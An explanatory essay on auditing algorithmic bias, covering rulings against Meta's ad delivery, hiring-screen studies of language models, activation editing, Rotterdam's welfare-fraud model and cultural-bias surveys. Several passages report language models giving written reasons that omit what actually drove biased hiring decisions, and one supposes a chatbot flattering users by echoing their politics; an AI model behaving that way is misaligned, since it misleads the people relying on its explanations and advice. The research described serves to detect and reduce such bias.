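On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by gender, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains that the institute accepted that Global Witness's research raised a presumption of discrimination and found that Meta had failed to refute it. The institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it. France's Defender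 of Rights also found indirect sex discrimination in a ruling of 10 October 2025, which Meta rejected, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

Under the presumption, the complainants in the Dutch case had to show a pattern, and Meta, which could see the internals, then had to justify it. The tests did not establish why the pattern arose. The algorithm might have predicted that men were more likely to click on ads for mechanic jobs, or other advertisers might have paid more to reach women. Either cause would produce the same audience, but Meta would have to fix each one differently.

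### When test inputs differ from real applicants

An advertiser on Facebook reaches Facebook's actual users, but an auditor who makes up résumés has to guess what the real applicants are like, and a wrong guess can hide a gap in selection rates between groups. Suppose the model selects 40% of applicants with a degree and 20% of those without, regardless of group. On a test set with the same share of graduates in each group, the gap is zero. If 80% of the real applicants in one group have degrees and only 30% in the other, the model selects 36% of the first group and 26% of the second, a ratio of 0.72.

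Goyal and colleagues' experiment avoided this problem because they drew the queries from the same kind of data they used to measure the true gap. In practice, the auditor needs to know the real mix of applicants, which usually means asking the employer for private records about them, though the model itself can stay private.

### Pooled results and small groups

An auditor with complete records can still miss a gap between demographic groups by averaging over different jobs. Bommasani and colleagues checked for this in records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants using online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of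 random players, and it recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant. They left out applicants who had not stated their race, and positions with fewer than 30 remaining applicants. They calculated selection rates first for all positions together, then for each position separately.

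| Group | Selection rate, all positions | Impact ratio, all positions | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

No group shows adverse impact when the data from all positions are pooled, which agrees with an earlier analysis by pymetrics's own researchers. But 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact on their group. If both groups had been recommended for those positions at the rate of the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have been recommended. Grouping positions by broad occupation revealed adverse impact only in architecture and engineering. Bommasani and colleagues recommend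 measuring each position separately, and note that official guidance on New York City's hiring law appears to tell auditors to pool the data.

However, splitting the data makes the groups smaller. The average position received about 2,400 applications. At the proportions in the whole dataset, about 86 of them would come from people who said they were Black and 342 from people who said they were White. If the White selection rate is 58.3%, a tool exactly at the four-fifths threshold has a gap of 11.7 percentage points between the two groups' selection rates. The 95% margin of error for groups of these sizes is also about 11.7 points, so an auditor would miss such a tool about half the time.

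Bias against combinations of attributes is harder still to detect. Among 10,000 applicants, a group that makes up 1% of the total has 100 members. At a selection rate near 30%, the gap between that group's rate and another's has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, however large the other group is. An auditor who checks many combinations will also find some differences by chance. In 60 comparisons with no real difference, about three would look significant at the usual 5% threshold. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this across positions, which reduced the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. Paired testing avoids the shortage of real applicants, since an auditor can write as many résumés for a small group as the test requires.

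The true figures are probably worse than those in the table, because 62% of applicants did not give one of the four races and the researchers had to leave out many positions. But the results come from one vendor's games, so they may not apply to résumé screening. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not say whether the screening for any position was illegal.

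The records showed another pattern that an audit of one employer would miss. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In Kline's data, where the companies did not share a single screening vendor, about as many applicants were rejected everywhere as would be expected by chance. To find out whether the rejected applicants had chosen unsuitable jobs, Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to rerun a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 applicants with usable results.

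All of this required only inputs, outputs and applicants' stated race, but no ordinary client could have collected these data. The company supplied them under an agreement that protected its proprietary information and gave it no power to edit or veto the research. Even with these records, Stanford University (2026) reports, the researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased. The games contain no obvious reference to race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

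### Clues in anonymised résumés

Some employers remove names from résumés, hoping to keep a model from discriminating. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested what the remaining details reveal. They collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore and had a language model write one résumé for each, without a name or personal interests. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of one of eight groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women). For example, a Malay applicant might speak Malay and volunteer at a mosque, and a man might build computers. They made five versions for each group, which together with the original gave 41 résumés per job and 4,100 in total.

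Eighteen language models judged the résumés in two ways. In the first, a model chose between the original résumé and the one with the added section, or declared a tie. Tan and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order reversed, in case the model favoured whichever résumé came first. In the second method, the model scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and they checked which groups reached the top score for each job.

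When asked, the models could identify ethnicity and gender very accurately. Their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed and mistaken identifications, were 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. Tan and colleagues examined one model more closely and found that languages alone were enough for it to identify ethnicity, while activities and hobbies provided most of the information about gender.

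Chinese men did best in both tests. Their average rank among the eight groups was 1.32 in the direct comparisons and 2.25 in the scoring. Indian applicants did worst in the direct comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scoring. On average, the best and worst groups' success rates differed by 6 to 7 percentage points.

In the direct comparisons, win rates averaged over all eight groups were typically about ten points away from an even split, so adding any section had a larger effect than which group the section suggested. An auditor who had compared only Malay résumés with the originals might have mistaken the effect of the section for an effect of ethnicity.

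Some activities are arguably relevant to the job, since membership of a robotics club could indicate technical skill, so Tan and colleagues ran a smaller test in which only the stated language differed. None of the jobs required a particular language, yet the Chinese version won most often in all four models tested. Because the cues were deliberately stereotypical and the résumés were synthetic, the results measure how easily such cues can sway a model but don't show how often employers' systems discriminate.

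This was still a black-box study, so an auditor can find such bias from outputs. But the researchers had to know which details to vary, and they relied on local knowledge to choose them. An auditor who only swapped names would have found nothing, because the screening model isn't given names. Asking the models to explain their decisions didn't make them fairer on average. The difference between groups rose slightly in the direct comparisons, from 0.065 to 0.072, though some models improved. Tan and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that a model's written reasons can justify a biased decision without mentioning what caused it.

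## What does access to the inside of a system add?

An auditor who finds a gap by examining outputs may not know what caused it, and a model's own explanation of its decisions is unreliable. Auditors disagree about whether they need to know the cause. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires white-box and outside-the-box access, and they list five limits of black-box testing. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company carries out black-box audits, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She accepts that three of the five limits exist but denies that they are flaws.

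| Limit, according to Casper and colleagues | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| Auditors can try only a few of the possible inputs, and have to guess which ones matter | She uses all the historical data she can get, which records how the system treated real people |
| Auditors can't study the system's parts separately | An audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and locating the fault is somebody else's job |
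| A system can pass simple statistical tests and still reason in a biased way | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Explanations worked out from outputs are often wrong | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense |
| The results give little help in fixing a fault | An auditor who was also paid to fix faults would have a conflict of interest |

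### Which questions need deeper access?

A discrimination case usually starts with the question of whether the system treated one group worse than another. O'Neil is right that an auditor can answer it by counting decisions about real people, and that the weights would add little. But her method needs the applicants' private records, which companies hand over or regulators demand.

Old records may also be a poor guide to a system's future decisions if the employer rewrites the system prompt or starts recruiting for a different job. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave on other inputs unless the auditor makes further assumptions.

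Looking inside a system might provide stronger assurance that it is unbiased. For example, a chatbot might flatter users by echoing their politics. If a classifier could not tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the chatbot would be unlikely to treat the two differently. For a résumé-screening model, the auditor would check whether a classifier can tell from the model's activations whether an applicant is a man or a woman.

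Models can usually identify an applicant's gender even without a name, as Tan and colleagues found with the language models they tested. A classifier trained on a model's internals can check for this information, but finding it doesn't show that the model uses it to decide, and failing to find it may only mean that the classifier was too weak. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

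*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because an auditor can get concrete evidence of how a particular system behaves only by running the trained model, not by reading its code and documents. Each deeper form of access also brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, which is what the developer fears. Google used a version of O'Neil's argument when it lobbied the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, saying there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

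### Models that looked fair until the test became realistic

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used both kinds of access on the same problem. They took 111 real résumés from IT workers and varied the names and pronouns on each to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. They then asked a language model to answer yes or no to interviewing each applicant. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and they averaged the results over all four.

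Interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by less than two percentage points in the four open-weight models when the prompt contained little else. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's description, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

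Karvonen and Marks could not predict which details would matter. Asking the commercial models to reason before they answered removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Because Meta's page praises diversity, the researchers tried deleting those passages, but the gaps stayed about the same size.

Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender as a factor in the commercial models' written reasoning. The researchers looked especially closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. In one example, the model wrote that "Tamika Williams" could improve the format of her résumé, but recommended an interview because of her 20 years of experience. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because the format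 was outdated.

This supports each side of the dispute on a different point. The models passed simple tests and failed harder ones, as Casper and colleagues warn can happen. But Karvonen and Marks found the gaps from outputs alone, which were all they could access in the commercial models. O'Neil could fairly say that the simple tests were bad. An employer's own records would have included the company's name and culture from the start, but those records would exist only after the system had judged real applicants.

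### Shifting activations to the midpoint

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the four open-weight models. A language model computes its activations in a series of layers, each of which works on the results of the one before. The method has four steps, here for gender:

1. Run the model on invented texts about men and about women, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
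2. Subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, meaning a list of numbers that describes how the activations typically differ between the groups. Divide each number by the usual spread of that activation, so that a few very variable ones don't dominate, and scale the list to length one.
3. Measure how far along this direction each group's average lies, and find the midpoint.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, shift its activations along the direction until they reach the midpoint. Repeat this for every word or word fragment, at every layer.

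If $v$ is the activation, $u$ the direction and $b$ the midpoint, the edited activation is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and skip the division by spread. The averages are (5, 5) for men and (1, 2) for women. Their difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.8, 0.6). Along this direction, the men's average lies at 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 and the women's at 2, so the midpoint is 4.5. A new résumé produces the activations (6, 3), which lie at 6.6. This is 2.1 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 2.1 × (0.8, 0.6) and leaves (4.32, 1.74). The edit moves every résumé to 4.5 along this direction and leaves everything else in the activations unchanged.

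After the edit, the gaps were typically below one percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on bias that the researchers had not used to build it. In another test, they replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. The unedited models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those from Georgetown and Emory. Editing the race direction, which came from separate invented texts, greatly reduced this gap too. This is fairly good evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college, and not just reacting to its prestige.

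The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. In the realistic setting, it also raised the average rate at which Gemma-3 12B accepted candidates for interview from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't easily explain a rise of 13.5 points. Even if race and gender each produced a 12-point gap, raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would increase the average by only 12 points, so the edit probably affected more than the bias.

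A developer can make this repair without showing anyone the weights, because it already has them, and an outsider can check from outputs whether the gap has closed. The stronger reason to give an auditor white-box access would be that activations reveal a bias before any test does. Karvonen and Marks also examined whether race- and gender-related features inside models that passed the simple tests predicted bias in the realistic tests. They found a suggestive correlation, but with few models and many ways to run the analysis, they drew no firm conclusion.

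### Differences that a behavioural test missed

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for bias that exists in a model's activations but not in its answers. In each of three small open-weight models, they first found a direction for expertise by averaging the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracting the average for sentences typical of a beginner. A user's expertise score is how far their message lies along this direction.

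The researchers then had GPT-5 write 100 work questions for each of 20 occupations, and added a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman". Each model answered every question five times, producing 10,000 answers per group. They measured behaviour by the reading level of the answers, calculated from sentence length and word difficulty. They reasoned that a model would write more simply for someone it represented as a novice.

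The expertise scores varied with race and gender, while the reading level hardly did. Income, unlike race and gender, affected the answers as well as the scores. The differences in scores did not follow a familiar stereotype. Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, whereas Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. When the user also mentioned having the relevant job, the differences between groups usually shrank in two of the models but often grew in Gemma-2-9B.

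Reading level is a narrow measure of behaviour. A model could give women worse advice in sentences of the same difficulty, and this test would not detect it. O'Neil's set of tests might well include one that detects it, so the study doesn't prove that outputs alone could not have revealed the difference.

### When does an internal difference matter?

One objection is that a difference between men's and women's expertise scores inside a model harms no one if both groups get the same employment decisions. A court that compares only decisions would find no disparity.

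Fuentes and Mueller reply with a causal test called steering, in which they added the expertise direction to the model's activations or subtracted it. In the question-answering task, adding it raised the reading level of the answers and subtracting it lowered the level. They also steered the models as the models judged the same kind of IT résumés that Karvonen and Marks used. The table shows the share of applicants each model would hire.

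| Model | Steered towards "expert" | No steering | Steered towards "novice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

Steering along this direction can change hiring decisions, but the researchers chose how strongly to steer. Strong steering could change decisions even if the much smaller natural differences between groups do not. In Llama-3-8B, steering towards "novice" cut the hiring rate by more than half. Yet without steering, the applicants the model rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, so this direction probably doesn't normally determine its decisions.

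Without steering, neither the hiring rates nor the expertise scores differed significantly by race or gender in the résumé task, so the evidence for hidden bias comes from the work questions. With 111 résumés per group, the margin of error on a hiring rate was up to nine percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a modest gap in either direction.

The midpoint edit is a more convincing causal test because it removes the natural difference instead of adding an artificial one. Karvonen and Marks found that the gap in interview rates closed when they removed the race direction, which gave them good reason to think the direction had helped cause the gap. An auditor can run this test only if the system already shows a gap.

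For a model with no such gap, an internal difference is at most a warning, and it would be unreasonable to fail a system on its activations alone. Fuentes and Mueller note that unusual prompts and further training have brought back other behaviour that developers had trained out of a model, and suggest that hidden bias could resurface in the same way. An auditor could use the warning to decide what to test next, such as prompts with realistic company details.

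### How alignment training changed hiring decisions

Developers train a language model in two main stages, first on a huge amount of ordinary text and then on selected examples that teach it to follow instructions and conform to human norms. The second stage is often called alignment training. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, asked which stage produces this kind of bias.

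Researchers created résumés for 177 US occupations, using public data on the skills, education and experience each requires. Each résumé stated the applicant's gender, race and whether they had a disability, and each of 29 models made 70,800 choices between two applicants. Because the researchers knew every applicant's qualifications, they could calculate how much weight a model gave to each characteristic. Across the 20 models that had been through alignment training, women were 13% more likely to be chosen than equally qualified men, and Black applicants were 8% more likely to be chosen than White ones. Applicants with a disability were 6% less likely to be chosen than those without one.

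For ten of these models, the researchers could also test a version that had not yet had alignment training. The percentages below are calculated from the changes that Wang and colleagues report between the two versions of each model.

| Comparison | Before alignment training | After | Growth in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with men | 3% more likely | 13% more likely | 396% |
| Black with White applicants | 2% more likely | 10% more likely | 413% |
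| Disabled with non-disabled applicants | 3% less likely | 8% less likely | 152% |

The growth figures are large partly because the effects started small. Before alignment training, the models' choices depended little on anything in the résumé. The training also increased the weight they gave to every qualification, by 235% to 352%. Gender and race therefore came to count for somewhat more relative to qualifications, while disability came to count for less, even though the disability penalty itself grew.

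Wang and colleagues examined Olmo-3, the only family of models in the study with fully open training data, to explain why disability fared worst. Among 110,295 safety-related examples used in its alignment training, 5.8% mentioned gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. Examples that argued for a group's equality were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. The researchers also measured how far each characteristic pushed the model's activations towards choosing an applicant. By the last layer of the largest Olmo-3 model, alignment training had raised this push for women and Black applicants and slightly lowered it for disabled applicants.

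The explanation is plausible, but it is based on a pattern across three groups. Testing it properly would require retraining the model with more examples about disability and seeing whether the penalty shrank.

The comparison of the two training stages used only outputs, but some came from an earlier version that customers of a commercial model normally can't use. A developer could let an auditor query that version on its own servers without sharing the weights of either version. The explanation from the training data is harder to obtain this way, because somebody has to read or search the examples.

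### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

The training data also include the answers the model learns to predict, and if the developer chooses these badly, the model can be biased even when it predicts them well. US hospitals used a commercial algorithm to select patients with complex needs for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

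Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, and compared each patient's score with later medical records. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for extra help. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the share of Black patients among those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

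The algorithm was biased because it predicted the cost of a patient's care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones. Massimo Ragnedda and Maria Laura Ruiu describe this as "competently predicting the wrong thing" in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026). An auditor who checked only how accurately the algorithm predicted costs could have missed the problem. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who chose a system's objective, what alternatives those people considered and which stand-ins they used for what they cared about.

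The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Based on the diagnosis, it then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined costs with the number of chronic illnesses, which reduced the bias by more than 80%.

O'Neil mentions the same algorithm, made by Optum, as a case where the auditor's whole job is to detect the harm. The scores and medical records were enough to detect it. But Obermeyer and colleagues say the approach was typical of the industry, so anyone who knew the cause could look for the same mistake in other hospitals' systems. A developer can disclose that cause by stating in one sentence what its model predicts, and no rival could rebuild the model from that sentence.

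### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Members of the public can't submit test cases to such a system, so even black-box access depends on the city. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and its partners made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam handed over the model itself (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). The city withheld the training data for privacy reasons but sent charts of each variable, and the journalists found the actual records in the code behind the charts. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) notes that the public didn't get a full picture of how the model worked until six years after its introduction.

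*Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes how the journalists tested the model. It combined 315 inputs, including age, gender, language and case workers' comments on people's appearance, using 500 decision trees. Each tree was a series of questions about a person that led to a number, and the model added up the numbers to get a risk score. To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training records, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged as high risk. The same method showed that people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as fluent speakers to be flagged.

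These are paired tests, and the city could have let an auditor run them without handing over the model. It also had its own code for checking whether certain groups were over-represented among the people flagged, but told the journalists it had never used the code. Rotterdam says it suspended the model after other internal checks found bias that the city could not remove.

The training records helped show why some of the scores were unreliable. Age affected the score more than any other input, and younger people scored higher. But only 52 people in the records were under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880, so the higher scores for young people were based on very few examples. The records also mixed people chosen at random with people investigated after anonymous tips or in campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half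 the people in the training data had broken the rules, compared with about 21% in the city's random checks.

An auditor could have discovered the shortage of young people from a chart of ages, without seeing individual records, and the city was willing to provide charts. The paired tests needed realistic combinations of all 315 inputs, but the journalists repeated them on invented records designed to resemble the real ones and got mostly similar results.

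Braun and colleagues had the model, its code and the training records, but they could not compare error rates. Rotterdam withheld the labels showing who had been found to commit fraud, again for privacy reasons. The journalists could therefore show that the model flagged women more often, but not whether it wrongly flagged them more often. The labels would have answered only part of that question, because investigators find more fraud in the groups they investigate most.

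## What does an audit for cultural bias need?

The journalists could count how many women Rotterdam's model flagged, but an auditor who wants to measure how far a chatbot leans towards one culture needs a standard for a balanced answer. Researchers disagree about what that standard should be.

### What would an unbiased answer look like?

Suppose a woman in India asks a chatbot whether she should keep working after she marries. An audit could compare the answer with what people in India think. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measures how much more individualist a model's advice is than survey answers from the user's country. *DiSCo* (2026) instead offers a model several everyday options, each typical of a different culture, and treats the model as unbiased if it chooses each culture's options equally often. With ten cultures, each would get 10% of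 the choices, regardless of its population.

Both standards have awkward results. If most people in a country think a wife should stay at home, a model that matches local opinion will discourage women from working, so removing the cultural bias would create a demographic one. Equal shares make sense only when the model has no information about the user, and a question written in Hindi already provides some.

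Culture is also harder to record than sex or age, so many studies use a person's country instead. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared people's preferences among chatbot answers in five countries and found substantial differences within each country, for example between people who preferred traditional values and those who preferred secular ones. A model could therefore match the average preferences in India exactly and still suit few Indians.

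### Comparing a model's answers with a survey

Many audits start from the World Values Survey, which put standard multiple-choice questions to 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). The usual method needs only black-box access:

1. Choose questions on which countries differ, such as whether divorce is justifiable.
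2. Put each question to the model with a fixed list of answers, and tell it to reply with one of them.
3. Repeat this many times with different wording, and record how often the model gives each answer.
4. Compute the distance between the model's answers and those of each country.
5. Average the distances over all the questions to see which countries the model most resembles.

A common measure for step 4 is the Wasserstein distance. Number the answers from 1 to $K$, and let $F(k)$ be the share of replies at answer $k$ or lower. Then

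$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left| F_{\text{model}}(k) - F_{\text{country}}(k) \right|$$

This is the average number of steps replies would have to move along the scale to turn one set of shares into the other. Here are invented figures for one question and two countries.

| Is divorce justifiable? | Country A | Country B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Never | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 2. Rarely | 30% | 20% | 20% |
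| 3. Sometimes | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| 4. Always | 10% | 30% | 20% |

The running totals are 50%, 80% and 90% for country A, 10%, 30% and 70% for country B, and 0%, 20% and 80% for the model. The model's distance from A is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.2, and its distance from B is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. The largest possible distance on this scale is 3, so the model is fairly close to B.

Some studies compare only the average answers. Here the averages are 1.8, 2.9 and 3.0, and they lead to the same conclusion. But averages can hide disagreement. A country split evenly between "never" and "always" has the same average as one split evenly between "rarely" and "sometimes".

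Another version of the method places countries and models on a map. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten survey questions to 12 models and combined the answers into two scores, one running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map. All ten, including four Chinese models, landed in the self-expression half, where earlier studies had placed Western models. But Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, so the Chinese models might have landed elsewhere if questioned in Chinese.

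### The language of the question

Jeripity Venkata tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a disagreement with a manager, for users from ten countries. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). From each score, Jeripity Venkata subtracted the country's average answer to a related survey question, converted to the same scale. For example, India's average on women's careers is 2.08, so advice with a score of 3.9 counts as 1.82 points too individualist.

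Over 840 answers, the average gap was +0.76. It was largest for Nigeria (+1.85) and negative only for Japan (−0.43). Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to an outdated stereotype of Japan as group-minded. However, Japan also had the most individualist survey score (4.07), so a model that gave everyone the same moderately individualist advice would produce a negative gap there too. A 3 from the scoring models also may not mean the same as a 3 on the converted survey scale. This matters less for comparisons between models. Gemini's average gap was 0.46, about half that of the other two.

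To isolate the effect of language, Jeripity Venkata stated the user's country in every prompt and changed only the language. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference.

In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) compared answers from 26 models with survey answers from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Nearly every model, including models specialised in Arabic, was less accurate when asked in Arabic, Persian or Turkish instead of English. The average loss was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers could not tell whether the models understood the cultures less well in those languages or were simply worse at the languages. An auditor who tests in one language therefore can't assume the result holds in another.

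### How much the results depend on the test

The main objection to these surveys is that trivial changes in the test can change the result. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions to five leading models. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data (0.114), so a model could appear to match a different country only because the format of the test had changed.

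They also asked the models to choose between cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Requiring a model to give its reasons first significantly changed its preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions they tested.

Khan and colleagues also retested an earlier finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The earlier researchers had made the model choose between two options. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral answer, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between 11 countries, and a ranking of countries appeared only when they removed it. A forced choice can still be a fair test of a system that has to choose, such as a hiring tool with one vacancy to fill, but it is weak evidence of what a chatbot would say when it can answer freely.

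To measure how unstable each model's answers to each question were, Nguyen and Ahmad added the spread across repeated runs to the spread across rewordings, and divided the total by the spread between models. In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the result exceeded 1, meaning that the noise was larger than the typical difference between models. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its original one in 25 of 29 rewordings. Changing only the tone of the system prompt moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the cultural map, about the distance between some countries.

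This ratio compares noise with the differences between models, so it can be high when all the models agree with one another but are far from Nigeria. A question may be too noisy to separate two models and still reveal a lean they share. This may be why the lean towards self-expression still appeared in Nguyen and Ahmad's results.

Refusals cause a separate problem. Llama 3.1-8B gave no answers to the questions on homosexuality and abortion, which are among those that divide cultures most.

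In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) partly defend such tests. They gave 20 models scenarios with two legitimate courses of action, and varied the topic and the role the model had to play. For 11 of the models, they also varied the randomness of the answers and switched between English and Russian. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. An auditor could therefore report that one model leans further than another on a given set of scenarios, but should be wary of stating how far either is from a particular country. Presenting the options in both orders and averaging the results is an easy way to remove one source of error. Khan and colleagues also recommend that auditors publish their test plan in advance, so that they can't pick the version with the most striking result.

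### Open-ended tasks and local testers

A stable survey could still measure the wrong thing. Didenko and colleagues cite research in which the values open models expressed in a questionnaire had almost no correlation (0.04) with those in their free-text responses to situations. Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas are closer to what people ask chatbots, but the advice has to be scored, and the two scoring models' results correlated only moderately (0.58).

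People from the culture concerned can do the scoring instead. For *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), representatives of five African communities each judged 40 AI-generated stories about their own community, then discussed them in 15 focus groups. Communities can also help decide the scoring criteria, as three did for *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026). This approach needs only the system's outputs, and it gives the people affected a say in what counts as a good answer, which a survey average can't do. But it is slow, and the result depends on whom the auditor invites.

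### Does the model lack knowledge, or fail to use it?

A chatbot may write about American weddings because it has learned little about Nigerian ones, or because it doesn't use what it has learned. More training data might fix the first problem but would do little for the second. Activations can help auditors distinguish the two.

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three open-weight models using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as olive oil. They ran statements about 22 countries through each model, picked the features that best distinguished the countries, and averaged them into a profile for each country. Then they gave the models creative writing tasks that mentioned no country. The activations were closest to the US profile in 33.1% of responses and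 to the UK profile in 26.9%.

The choice of countries probably affected these figures. Seven of the 22 were English-speaking, counting England and Scotland separately from the UK, and none was in South America or sub-Saharan Africa. Khanuja and colleagues also strengthened a country's features while the model wrote. Judges compared the results from Gemma-2-9B with what it wrote when simply told where the user was from. They found the output with strengthened features more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. The model evidently contained more information about these cultures than it normally used. To repeat this, an auditor would need white-box access or a developer willing to run the analysis on its own machines.

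Training data can show where a model lacks knowledge. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) traced the open model OLMo-7B's output about the food and clothing of 110 cultures to its published training text. The model produced more specific, memorised items for cultures that appeared often in the text, and none for some that appeared rarely.

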